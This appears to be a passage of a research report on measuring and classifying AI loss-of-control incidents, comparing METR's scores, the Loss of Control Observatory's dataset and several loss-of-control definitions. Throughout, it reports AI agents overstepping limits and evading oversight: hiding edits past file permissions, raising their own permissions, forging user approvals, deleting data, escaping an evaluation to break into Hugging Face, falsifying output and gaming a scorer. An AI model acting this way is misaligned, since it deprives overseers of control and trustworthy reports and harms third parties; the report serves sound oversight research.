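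Developers may still hesitate to report conduct that makes their models look dangerous, especially if competitors stay silent. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that the European Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether that position will hold in practice. The reassurance matters more for interference than for injuries, because relatives, doctors or police can usually raise the alarm about a death, while the developer may be the only party that knows its model disabled a monitor.

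## Severity measured by what the AI system did

An AI system that deceives its developer without doing damage gets the lowest grade on a scale of harm, and most reporting laws don't cover it. A scale can avoid this by grading what the system did. METR grades the events in its catalogue by how far the agent went beyond its task and how much it concealed. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which runs the Loss of Control Observatory, grades transcripts that AI users share online. Both schemes can grade an agent that lied to its user but did no damage. But someone has to judge whether the agent acted deliberately, and a deception that nobody noticed can't be graded.

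### METR's scores for overreach and deception

METR scores each incident separately for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions. An agent would score only for overreach if it openly used a password nobody gave it, and only for deception if it stayed within its task but lied about the result. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both.

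Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. The tier doesn't depend on the amount of damage, which affects ratings on MIT's severity scale, or on whether the behaviour has already appeared outside research, which helps set the Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels.

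The hidden edits would probably fall in the middle tiers on both scores. Mythos Preview got past a file permission, a routine security measure, and kept its edits out of a change history that reviewers routinely use. Nothing suggests that it resisted any investigation.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then places each incident within its tier. For overreach, it considers how hard the same feat would have been for a person, and for deception, how hard the conduct would have been to detect reliably. Seven of the incidents come from the system card for Opus 4.7, so the model was partly grading its own conduct. Self-grading has a limited effect because the model only adjusts positions within a tier, but a grader from another company would be a useful check.

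METR concludes that routine monitoring, "if applied", could catch all 44 incidents, even the five that could have fooled a user on closer review. A company that doesn't monitor its agents would not benefit. METR also marks the incidents that came close in severity to what an agent would need to set up a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run outside their developer's control.

These tiers depend on what counts as "routine" monitoring, which will change. If companies adopt better monitors, some conduct that now takes a special investigation to uncover will become easy to catch and could drop a tier. Anyone comparing scores from different years would need to use the same definition of "routine" throughout.

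The number of incidents is less informative than the scores, because it depends heavily on how METR found them:

| Source | Incidents | How they were selected |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 | The most interesting cases from a quick review of more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | Every individual incident with enough detail, found by an AI agent searching public documents |
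| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | The same |
| Companies that took part in METR's assessment | 2 | Shared anonymously |

METR leaves out tests designed to elicit misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has seven times as many public incidents as OpenAI, but this probably reflects how much detail each company publishes rather than how its models behave. METR acknowledges that incidents are also harder to grade when public descriptions lack detail.

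### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, used a source that doesn't depend on developers' disclosures. They searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. The search words ranged from "sandbagging" to "yikes". This produced 3,391,950 posts, which they narrowed down in three steps:

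1. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant. The researchers told it to keep anything borderline, and 183,420 posts remained.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post, including any screenshots, and scored it from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. 895 posts scored at least 5.
3. Software merged posts about the same event, using their wording, the product and the type of action. After a further review of every group of three or more posts, 698 incidents remained.

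Merging posts about the same event made a large difference to the total, since 112 of the 895 posts were about Summer Yue's emails. But the software sometimes merged posts about different events. It combined six posts about Claude deleting data, although each user had lost something different, and the review separated them. The review did not cover merged pairs, so some errors probably remain, but each would change the total by only one.

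The scores were distributed as follows:

| Score | What it means | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | The post is irrelevant, unsupported or too ambiguous | Not counted |
| 5 | Scheming or related behaviour is more plausible than a mundane explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the report's credibility is in some doubt | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, limited in scope or severity | 152 |
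| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of significant misalignment or notable covertness | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious behaviour that is clearly strategic and covert | 0 |

In many of these incidents, the AI system interfered with oversight. After an operator revoked one agent's access to the chat service Discord, the agent took over another agent's account and kept posting. A Gemini agent that was only supposed to plan reportedly started a second agent with permission to change the code. Damage was not required for either report to qualify.

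The total of 698 includes incidents other than interference with oversight, because incidents qualify if they show either misalignment or covertness. In the only incident to score 8, an agent publicly attacked a maintainer of the software library matplotlib, and no one has reported that the agent concealed anything from an overseer. The dataset also includes a lawsuit over a chatbot that allegedly reinforced a user's paranoid delusions.

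Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AIID had captured only a small fraction of their incidents. The OECD's monitor recorded the study's nearly 700 cases as a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), and later did the same with the July figures.

### Evidence and seriousness in one score

The 0 to 9 score combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour, so two very different reports can both get a 5. For example, one could be a developer's complete transcript of a coding agent changing one line of a settings file it was told to leave alone, which is excellent evidence of minor behaviour. A 6 might fit too, but Claude was instructed to choose the lower score when uncertain. The other report could be an engineer's cropped screenshot suggesting that an agent switched off a company's audit log and then told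 staff it was still running, which is partial evidence of much more serious behaviour.

If the engineer later posted the full transcript, the audit-log case could rise to an 8 even though the agent had done nothing more. A rise in average scores could therefore mean that agents were behaving worse or that users were providing better evidence.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues intended the score as a guide to which incidents to investigate first, not as an absolute measure of severity. It makes sense for that purpose, because an investigator with limited time will want cases that are both serious and well documented. But they also told Claude that scores of 7 to 9 should, in aggregate, reliably indicate trends. That is difficult because the score mixes evidence with seriousness, and because only 30 incidents scored 7 or above in five months.

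The information needed to separate misalignment from covertness may already exist, because Claude also had to rate each one from "none" to "very high" and record the type of evidence. The published results use only the combined score. Totals for the separate ratings would show, for example, whether agents were concealing more or just disobeying more.

Harm has its own scale, from 0 to 6, based largely on the response that the damage required:

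| Harm score | Consequences |
|---|---|
| 0, none | No adverse consequences |
| 1, very low | A deviation from what people wanted, but nothing to repair |
| 2, low | Routine corrective action |
| 3, medium | Non-routine work, such as specialist help or significant resources |
| 4, high | Severe or disruptive consequences, or a need for outside intervention, with significant harm |
| 5, very high | Widespread, severe and persistent harm to large populations |
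| 6, catastrophic | Global and irrecoverable harm |

This suits software, where a good backup can make restoring a lost database routine. It also means that the same deletion might score 2 for a careful user and 3 or 4 for a careless one. The hidden edits would score 0 or 1, but under the definition of 0, the scheming itself may still have warranted a response. This is a sensible way to grade harmless deception because a low harm score doesn't imply that the conduct was unimportant.

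The harm scores may not be very precise. The scale has seven grades, but the instructions gave Claude only five to choose from, leaving out "very low" and "catastrophic". Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't publish the number of incidents at each grade, but they describe most of the harm as limited, low in severity or easy to recover from, with a few exceptions.

### Agreement between the raters

Two expert reviewers independently rated 52 posts to test the 0 to 9 score. Their weighted kappa was 0.70, compared with 0.31 for the two reviewers in the MIT pilot. The two tests were too different to show whether people agree more about conduct than about damage. The 52 posts included clear examples of scheming-related behaviour as well as posts with no evidence of it, and raters can easily tell a 1 from a 7. In the MIT pilot, most ratings were probably at the bottom of the scale, which tends to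 lower kappa. A fairer comparison would use the study's own harm scores for the same 52 posts, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues report no agreement figure for those.

The researchers also ran nine language models on the posts, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the reviewers' consensus, with a kappa of 0.77, and was the most consistent across runs. This doesn't show that Claude judges better than a person. The consensus was usually the average of the two reviewers' scores, which is easier to match than either reviewer's scores alone because averaging removes some of their idiosyncrasies. Choosing the best of nine models on the same 52 posts also slightly inflates the top result.

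The total depends heavily on how reliably Claude separates a 4 from a 5, which an overall kappa doesn't measure. Nearly three-quarters of the 698 reported incidents scored exactly 5, the minimum for inclusion, so a threshold one point higher would have left 182.

### Telling deception from error

Damage can be rated without judging intent, because a deleted database is the same loss whether the agent misread its instructions or defied them, but rating conduct usually requires that judgment. METR includes only incidents in which the agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues told Claude to assume a mundane error when in doubt.

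The most destructive incidents are often the weakest evidence of intent. In one, a user asked Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the user's D: drive, including years of photographs. In another, Amazon's coding tool Kiro decided to delete and recreate an environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Misunderstanding or poor judgement could explain both, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the same of most of the severe harms they found. A database that selects incidents by damage will therefore tend to collect incidents that reveal little about deception.

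An agent's sequence of actions is usually better evidence. For example, one agent found that it was blocked from deleting files and looked for another way to delete them. OpenAI's Codex, running in a read-only mode, noted the restriction in its written reasoning, then raised its own permissions and saved a file. Since Codex had noted the restriction, the breach doesn't appear to be accidental. But written reasoning may not reflect an agent's actual reasoning, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues advise more caution about incidents where it is the main evidence.

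Confessions call for even more caution, because a chatbot may simply agree with an accusation and may have no reliable way of knowing why it produced an earlier answer. Several of the incidents include an admission that the model made after its user confronted it. One agent had recommended a design that kept it in a central role and, when questioned, attributed this to a "control bias".

Forged approvals are particularly hard to interpret. In one incident, Claude wrote itself a message approving a website's deployment, deployed the site, and then claimed the user had sent the message. The Observatory has since found similar cases, according to the Chinese technology news report *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (IT之家, 2026). In one, an agent imitated its user's writing style to invent an instruction to delete a source code directory.

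A language model that asks for approval and then writes the user's reply itself may have done so by mistake, even though it looks like forgery. Language models work by continuing a text, so the model might write the reply as the next part of the conversation and then treat it as real. Imitation of the user's style doesn't show which happened, because a mistaken continuation would probably imitate the style too. Comparing the invented replies with real ones would be more informative. If the invented replies granted permission far more often than users do, a random slip would be a poor explanation.

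The user lost control in either case, because the rule requiring approval offered no protection. Reviewers can record that without settling what the model intended. The cause matters more for deciding what to do next. Software that reliably labels the author of each message might solve the problem if the model confused its own text with the user's, but a model that was looking for a way around the rule might find another.

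Unlike a researcher with a single screenshot from X, developers can also rerun the task many times, varying whether the agent has reason to think someone is checking its work. An honest mistake should occur about as often in both conditions, while the frequency of strategic concealment should change.

Reviewers will also draw the line between error and deception differently as models improve. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect incompetence to become a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behaviour. That inference is reasonable in any one case, but it means reviewers in 2027 may count conduct as deception that they would have dismissed as a mistake in 2025.

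### What a rising count can mean

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase that is far too large to be chance. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. In a statistical model of the daily counts, incidents grew by about 47% a month, or roughly 27% after the researchers allowed for the growth in both kinds of post. More talk about AI therefore seems to explain some but not all of the increase.

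This adjustment doesn't account for how many people were using agents. OpenClaw and several models designed for agentic work came out during the study. If the use of agents had grown fivefold, the count could have risen fivefold with no change in how often agents misbehaved. The share of screened posts that scored at least 5 also rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, which could mean that more users were posting clear transcripts. Yue's case received wide attention in the final month and may have encouraged others to share theirs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use and changes in reporting are both possible explanations.

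The Observatory's later figures put the summer increase in perspective. IT之家 gives totals of 158 for June and 306 for July, as well as 338 for the 30 days to 7 August. Converted to daily averages, they can be compared with the original study, assuming the Observatory kept roughly the same method:

| Period | Incidents | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
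| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The near-doubling in July mostly returned the count to its level in early spring. The early August figure was a record, but only about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. Changes in use, or in what people posted, are a more natural explanation for swings of this size, since it seems unlikely that agents became half as prone to misbehave by June and then twice as prone in July. InternetUA reports that the share of cases with more serious consequences also rose over the summer, but gives no figure. By 9 August the Observatory had identified 1,664 incidents.

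Any count of this kind is the product of several quantities:

recorded incidents = agent sessions × rate of interference × share of cases that reach the record

The invented figures below show why the count alone can't reveal which quantity changed:

| Situation | Sessions | Interference per 1,000 sessions | Share that reaches the record | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 1 | 10% | 100 |
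| More use | 2 million | 1 | 10% | 200 |
| More interference | 1 million | 2 | 10% | 200 |
| Better detection | 1 million | 1 | 20% | 200 |
| More interference, better hidden | 1 million | 2 | 5% | 100 |

The last row is the most worrying, because interference doubles and the count stays the same.

The Observatory believes its figures are too low. A case is counted only if a user notices the behaviour, recognises that it matters and posts about it publicly. Most of the users who did so in 2026 were software developers, according to Eastern Eye. Confidentiality rules prevent many other professionals from sharing transcripts. Deception may also become harder to notice as models improve, in which case the share of missing cases would grow and distort the trend.

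The dataset includes only deceptions that someone discovered. In one, Grok told a user over several months about review queues and ticket numbers for edits to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, when no such system existed. In another, a Kimi model spent seven hours pretending to be Claude Opus before it confessed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear cases of unfaithful reasoning, which they suggest may be too subtle to notice outside experiments. They also found no cases of a model deliberately underperforming on a test, but ordinary users would rarely see such a test. The lack of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that these behaviours are absent.

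METR found no agent that effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, but an agent that succeeded might leave nothing to catalogue. The finding is stronger for METR's own evaluations, where METR has the transcripts, than for incidents that companies chose to publish.

The missing share may be growing. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that advanced AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities. If so, a flat or falling count over the next few years would not be very reassuring.

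A developer can estimate how much deception its monitor misses by planting known examples in its agents' logs. If the monitor catches 40 of 50 planted cases, it presumably catches about 80% of similar real ones, so 80 detected cases would suggest about 100 in total. The true total is probably higher, because a capable model may hide its conduct better than the people who wrote the examples did. The Observatory can't run even this check on its users, because it sees only what they choose to post.

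## Degrees of lost control

Several schemes grade how far an AI system has moved outside human control and how hard it would be to regain that control. These grades address more directly whether people could still stop the system, which even a complete count of deceptions would not show. The schemes deal mainly with catastrophes, so minor interference falls at the bottom of their scales or outside them.

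The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This excludes interference that people can reverse quickly and easily. For example, Summer Yue couldn't use her phone to stop her email agent, but she regained control by running to a computer. Anthropic could still examine and replace the model that hid its edits. The definition also excludes a model that evades a monitor once and then keeps working normally under its developer's supervision.

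The 2025 edition instead required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", a test that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses. If engineers knew they could end an incident by switching off every data centre in a country for a month, the path would be clear but extremely costly, so the newer definition would cover the incident but the older one arguably would not. Neither definition specifies how much money or time recovery must take to count as too costly.

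Other definitions cover much more. The EU Code of Practice refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, taken literally, describes what happened to Yue. The definition in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill of September 2025, includes systems that break their operators' rules or subvert oversight, so it would probably cover the hidden edits. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. A database that counted "loss of control" without choosing one of these definitions could report anything from zero cases to hundreds.

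### Deviation, bounded and strict loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to find out what researchers mean by "loss of control". In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were detailed enough for them to estimate the economic cost. Four of these end in human extinction. The other eight are two engineered pandemics, two disruptions of critical infrastructure, a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

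They placed the 12 scenarios on a graph with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both preventing the AI system from doing more damage and halting any harmful process it has already started. An engineered virus, for example, would keep spreading after someone had switched off the system that designed it. The graph led to three categories:

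| Category | Definition | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience that is relatively easy to contain | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering that is difficult, but possible, to contain | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent harm, such as human extinction | 4 |

Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at a cost of about $1.4 billion. They took it from a 2011 US government assessment of threats to the country, which set the cost threshold for a national-level event at $100 million for hazards such as earthquakes and floods, and $1 billion for a cyberattack on data. They chose the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation.

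To fit very different costs on one graph, they used a logarithmic score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, and the cheapest of the 12 scenarios, at about $30 billion, scores 71. A $1 event scores 0, and an event that cost nothing has no score because zero has no logarithm. The hidden edits therefore can't be plotted unless someone estimates the cost of the time Anthropic spent investigating them. In Stix and colleagues' verbal categories, the edits would be a deviation at most, and only the two higher categories count as "loss of control". The events they class as deviations include a coding agent deleting an entire database against instructions and OpenAI's agent Operator making an unauthorised purchase.

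Persistence should give interference more weight, since an agent that people can't stop is dangerous even before it does damage. But Stix and colleagues had too little information to estimate persistence separately, so they used the same cost estimate for both axes. Every scenario therefore has equal scores for severity and persistence. They consider the two roughly equivalent for these 12 disasters, which is reasonable, but the assumption fails for less damaging events. A model that copied itself to a server nobody could find and then did nothing would be too hard to contain to count as a deviation, but would do too little damage to count as bounded loss of control.

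Stix and colleagues infer from the 12 scenarios that the term doesn't apply to events below the national threshold. This is weak evidence for where lost control begins, because the scenarios reflect what worries researchers most, and researchers have little reason to write a detailed scenario about an AI system that does $10,000 of damage.

Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations may be warning signs, or "canaries in the coal mine", and that people may not be able to identify the moment when they lost control. But the taxonomy's category doesn't separate those deviations from ordinary mistakes. To tell the two apart, an analyst would have to know what the agent did and whether anyone could have stopped it, and neither axis, as Stix and colleagues measured it, contains that information.

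### The cost of getting control back

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the 2026 safety report's definition but treats its two cases separately. Governments need a plan to contain the system if regaining control would be extremely costly, but they can only prepare beforehand if it would be impossible. Preparation can also move a scenario from the second case to the first. For example, if people could always cut the power to a robot factory by hand, an AI system that took over the factory's software would be easier to stop. The classification therefore depends on society's defences as well as the system's abilities, so the same conduct could receive a lower grade in a better-prepared country.

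The next division is between adversarial and accidental loss of control. In adversarial cases, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. Accidental cases arise from how people and systems depend on each other, such as when many agents interact too fast for anyone to intervene. An intelligent adversary may adapt to countermeasures, so Gruetzemacher recommends escalating them and keeping each one in place until people have verified that it worked. Accidental cases call for circuit breakers, which are automatic interventions that are quick to reset, like a halt in stock trading.

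Both types have three response classes, based on how much disruption the incident justifies:

| Class | Disruption justified | Adversarial response | Accidental response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No significant restriction of critical infrastructure, and at most the disruption of one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, AI countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
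| 1 | Significant restriction of critical infrastructure | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international coordination | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Most interference with oversight would fall into two minor categories. "Sub-LOC" (LOC stands for loss of control) means that oversight is weakened or autonomy partially fails, but there is a straightforward way to regain full control. A "nuisance rogue" resists shutdown or tries to preserve itself, but lacks the abilities or access that would make it hard to contain. The hidden edits resemble sub-LOC, because they weakened oversight and Anthropic could easily recover. But sub-LOC belongs to the accidental branch,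 and the model apparently concealed its edits deliberately. The adversarial branch doesn't fit well either, because Anthropic believes the model was trying to finish a task, not to escape control.

Class 0 is also hard to reconcile with the definition of lost control. It includes incidents that a developer can trivially stop without outside help, yet Gruetzemacher says that regaining control can be extremely costly in every class. An incident could perhaps be easy to stop and still leave expensive damage, but one that a developer can stop and repair cheaply doesn't meet the definition.

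The scheme is more useful for showing how the difficulty of recovery can change during an incident. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period after a capable system has begun to operate independently but before it has spread or set up backup infrastructure. Shutting down one group of servers might be enough on the first day, but a month later recovery might require a network shutdown. A grade assigned on the first day would be out of date by then, even if the system had done no damage.

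Stopping a system may not be enough to regain control of it. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which halts the incident, from neutralisation, which removes the threat before people lift the restrictions. For instance, a contained system could have left dormant copies on other devices. A record that marks an incident only as "contained" could therefore lead readers to think people have recovered more control than they have.

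### Warning levels based on accumulated evidence

The Institute for Security and Technology borrowed its method from intelligence agencies, which watch for signs of a coming attack. It lists seven behaviours that could signal loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation) and drift away from intended behaviour over time. It calls these "indicators", and documented cases of them "indications". The warning level depends on the indications that have accumulated:

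| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use, with consistent patterns across deployments; two or more indicators in the same system; signs that the behaviour is becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
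| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in a single case; evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems able to operate outside their intended limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, with corrective measures ineffective and harm at scale; or a system successfully pursuing misaligned goals on its own, with effects that cascade through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

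Deception that does no damage counts for more here than on a scale of economic cost, because an incident can raise the level without harming anyone. How much the hidden edits count depends on whether each condition for level 4 is sufficient on its own. If so, one good example of strategic concealment would justify a "severe" warning, but if all the conditions must hold, it would contribute very little. Both readings are possible because the Institute joins some of the conditions with "and/or" and only lists others. Requiring all of them seems more sensible, since otherwise a single minor cover-up could take the warning from level 1 to level 4.

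No level specifies how many incidents must occur or over what period, so wider use of AI agents alone could raise the warning level. The Institute published the scheme in February 2026 without saying which level applied at the time. The Loss of Control Observatory has since collected hundreds of cases from many products, which would support at least level 3 if one accepts users' screenshots as evidence.

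Levels 0 to 3 of the scale mostly describe how much evidence people have found, while level 5 describes a world in which controls no longer work. A well-hidden failure of control could therefore exist while the official warning was still at level 2.

The number of findings is a poor guide if the research behind them is weak. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, covered all of it, and had results that would hold outside the experiment. They judged the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality, not a probability. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use.

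The models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict doesn't describe the systems of late 2026. Its more lasting point is that evidence about the most dangerous behaviour may never become strong, because researchers can't responsibly let a system escape to see whether it would. If a warning scheme requires proof from realistic conditions, that proof might not come until a real emergency.

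### An event, a state and a trend

These schemes conflict partly because they grade different things. An event is something that happens at a particular time, such as an agent switching off a log. A state is how well people can observe, correct and stop a system over a period, whether or not anything goes wrong. A trend is a change across many events or systems. Stix and colleagues grade events by their outcomes, the 2026 safety report defines a state, and the Institute's lower levels grade evidence of a trend. METR's tiers also apply to events, but they concern conduct.

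Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its payroll software. One night the agent switches off its activity log for ten minutes to finish a job faster. Nobody loses any money, and the event itself is minor. But when staff investigate, they find a serious ongoing problem: the agent has held the only working administrator password for six months, and they can't remove its access without stopping everyone's pay.

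Now suppose the agent had instead deleted the payroll database by mistake, at a cost of $5 million. The log recorded every step, an engineer stopped the agent within a minute, and staff removed its access with one command. This event is much worse, but the company kept control of the agent. On the scale that Stix and colleagues use, the deletion scores 45 and the gap in the log has no score, so the case in which staff had less control ranks lower.

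Safety engineers separate dangerous states from the losses that may follow. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies one of their methods, which examines how a system could enter a hazardous state, to AI companies. A controller, meaning whoever or whatever directs the process, may do something unsafe despite having correct information, or because the information is wrong or late. It may also give the right command, but the command may not get through or the process may not respond. The hidden edits weakened control by giving Anthropic's reviewers incomplete information, and fixing that requires a better log. Yue's control was weakened because her agent didn't obey the right command, and fixing that requires a better stop button.

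The same analysis includes loss of human control over a company's infrastructure or code in its list of losses, along with lost revenue and damaged reputation. A company that adopted this list would count lost control as a loss even if it caused no other loss.

A dangerous state can also develop without any event for an incident database to record. In passive loss of control, staff gradually stop checking an agent's work because it is usually right, and after a few years nobody remembers how to do the work without it. The agent has deceived no one and broken no rule, but switching it off might severely disrupt the company.

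Events can become rarer while the systems themselves stay just as inclined to break limits. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, expresses the chance that an agent gets outside its approved limits on a given attempt as a product:

chance of escape = chance that the agent tries × chance that the environment lets it succeed

If an agent tries to exceed its limits 2% of the time and its environment lets half of those tries succeed, it escapes 1% of the time. If engineers tighten its permissions so that only one try in 20 succeeds, the rate falls to 0.1%. Control has improved, but the agent behaves no better, and it could become dangerous again if moved to a system with looser permissions. Bouke warns that how often an agent tries and how often it succeeds aren't fully independent, because what an agent tries depends partly on what its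 environment offers. The distinction still matters, since the environment let the agent's action succeed in 20 of the 22 incidents Bouke audited.

Who lost control also matters. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it at one level and keep it at another. Yue briefly lost control of her inbox but kept control of the computer. In the payroll example, the staff lost control of the agent, but the company that developed it might still have been able to shut it down. A database with only a yes-or-no field for lost control would not record these differences.

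Gruetzemacher mentions another way to describe a state, reporting that Whittlestone and Hobbs (2026), at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, base their definition of loss of control on misalignment, corrigibility and empowerment. Corrigibility usually means that a system accepts correction, and empowerment presumably means how much it can do. Reviewers could assess all three before anything went wrong. The agent with the payroll password would be a concern because of the power it had accumulated, even if it was aligned and followed instructions.

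### Whether to reserve the term for catastrophe

Gruetzemacher favours a narrow definition of "loss of control" because catastrophic incidents call for a different kind of response. Officials who might have to shut down networks or power stations need a term that doesn't also cover an email agent that ignores instructions. A false alarm could do great harm, since the most drastic shutdowns could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Stix and colleagues add that applying the term to minor failures could make people sceptical of the real danger.

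An expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) complained that the term "loss of control" covers a "very wide spectrum". Bollinger and colleagues agree that a chatbot getting around a safety rule and a superintelligent system resisting shutdown are different problems that need different responses. They still prefer a graded term that covers both how severe a loss is and how it develops over time. People may lose control through many small steps, none of which looks catastrophic. Bollinger and colleagues point out that as agents prove useful, operators review their work less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up.

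Their own paper shows how much the number of incidents depends on the definition. They say that nobody has confirmed a real loss-of-control incident that they could use to test their methods, but they also describe the Observatory's 698 cases as evidence worth monitoring. The number is zero under a narrow definition and would probably stay there until a warning came too late to help. A graded definition includes hundreds of incidents, most of them far from catastrophic.

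A graded definition of loss of control can become too broad to be useful. Chin and colleagues say that AI far less capable than a superintelligence can reduce people's control to varying degrees, and that this has long been possible. By their definition, almost any unreliable software that stops people from reaching their goals could reduce control a little. A record of all such cases would mostly measure how often technology fails.

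The narrow term suits emergency powers better, because a mistaken declaration could do enormous damage. For monitoring, a grade for reduced controllability is more useful, because it can change before a catastrophe happens. Both can use the same evidence if records state how long recovery took, who had to intervene and what they had to shut down. Yue's entry would show that recovery took a few minutes and a run to another computer. An official deciding whether an incident was "extremely costly" could compare that with a recovery that took a week and required shutting down a data centre.

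## Five incidents classified under each scheme

This section applies each scheme to the same five incidents to show how the schemes differ. All five happened or came to light in 2026. In two, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. In a third, an agent tried and failed to deceive strangers. In a fourth, an agent publicly attacked a person who had rejected its work. In the fifth, Mythos Preview made its hidden edits at Anthropic. The classifications depend on the damage, whom the system deceived, whose oversight it affected, what ended the event, and sometimes whether the system thought it was in a test.

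### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in an environment that was supposed to be closed, with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find material that would help with their tasks. They ran code on 41 server processes in Hugging Face's live systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data, but agents also took administrator control of parts of its research infrastructure, which it had to rebuild.

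METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the fullest account of the deception. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another shared an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks with no legitimate solution, so they looked for ways to get the automated scorer to accept a cheat as genuine. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

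At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified command output, although all the falsifications that METR noticed were small, obvious tests. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The agents worried most about the scorer, which they expected to read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but METR believes that OpenAI had never set it up to do so.

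The agents knew they were in an evaluation. METR found that they also recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, so they can't be excused as having mistaken Hugging Face for part of the exercise.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents in the same evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline, then resumed cyber evaluations two days later. The attack on Hugging Face ended largely without OpenAI's help. Many of the agents' runs stopped at once around the start of 12 July, for reasons METR doesn't know, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal research model responsible for most of the activity.

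### Break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations

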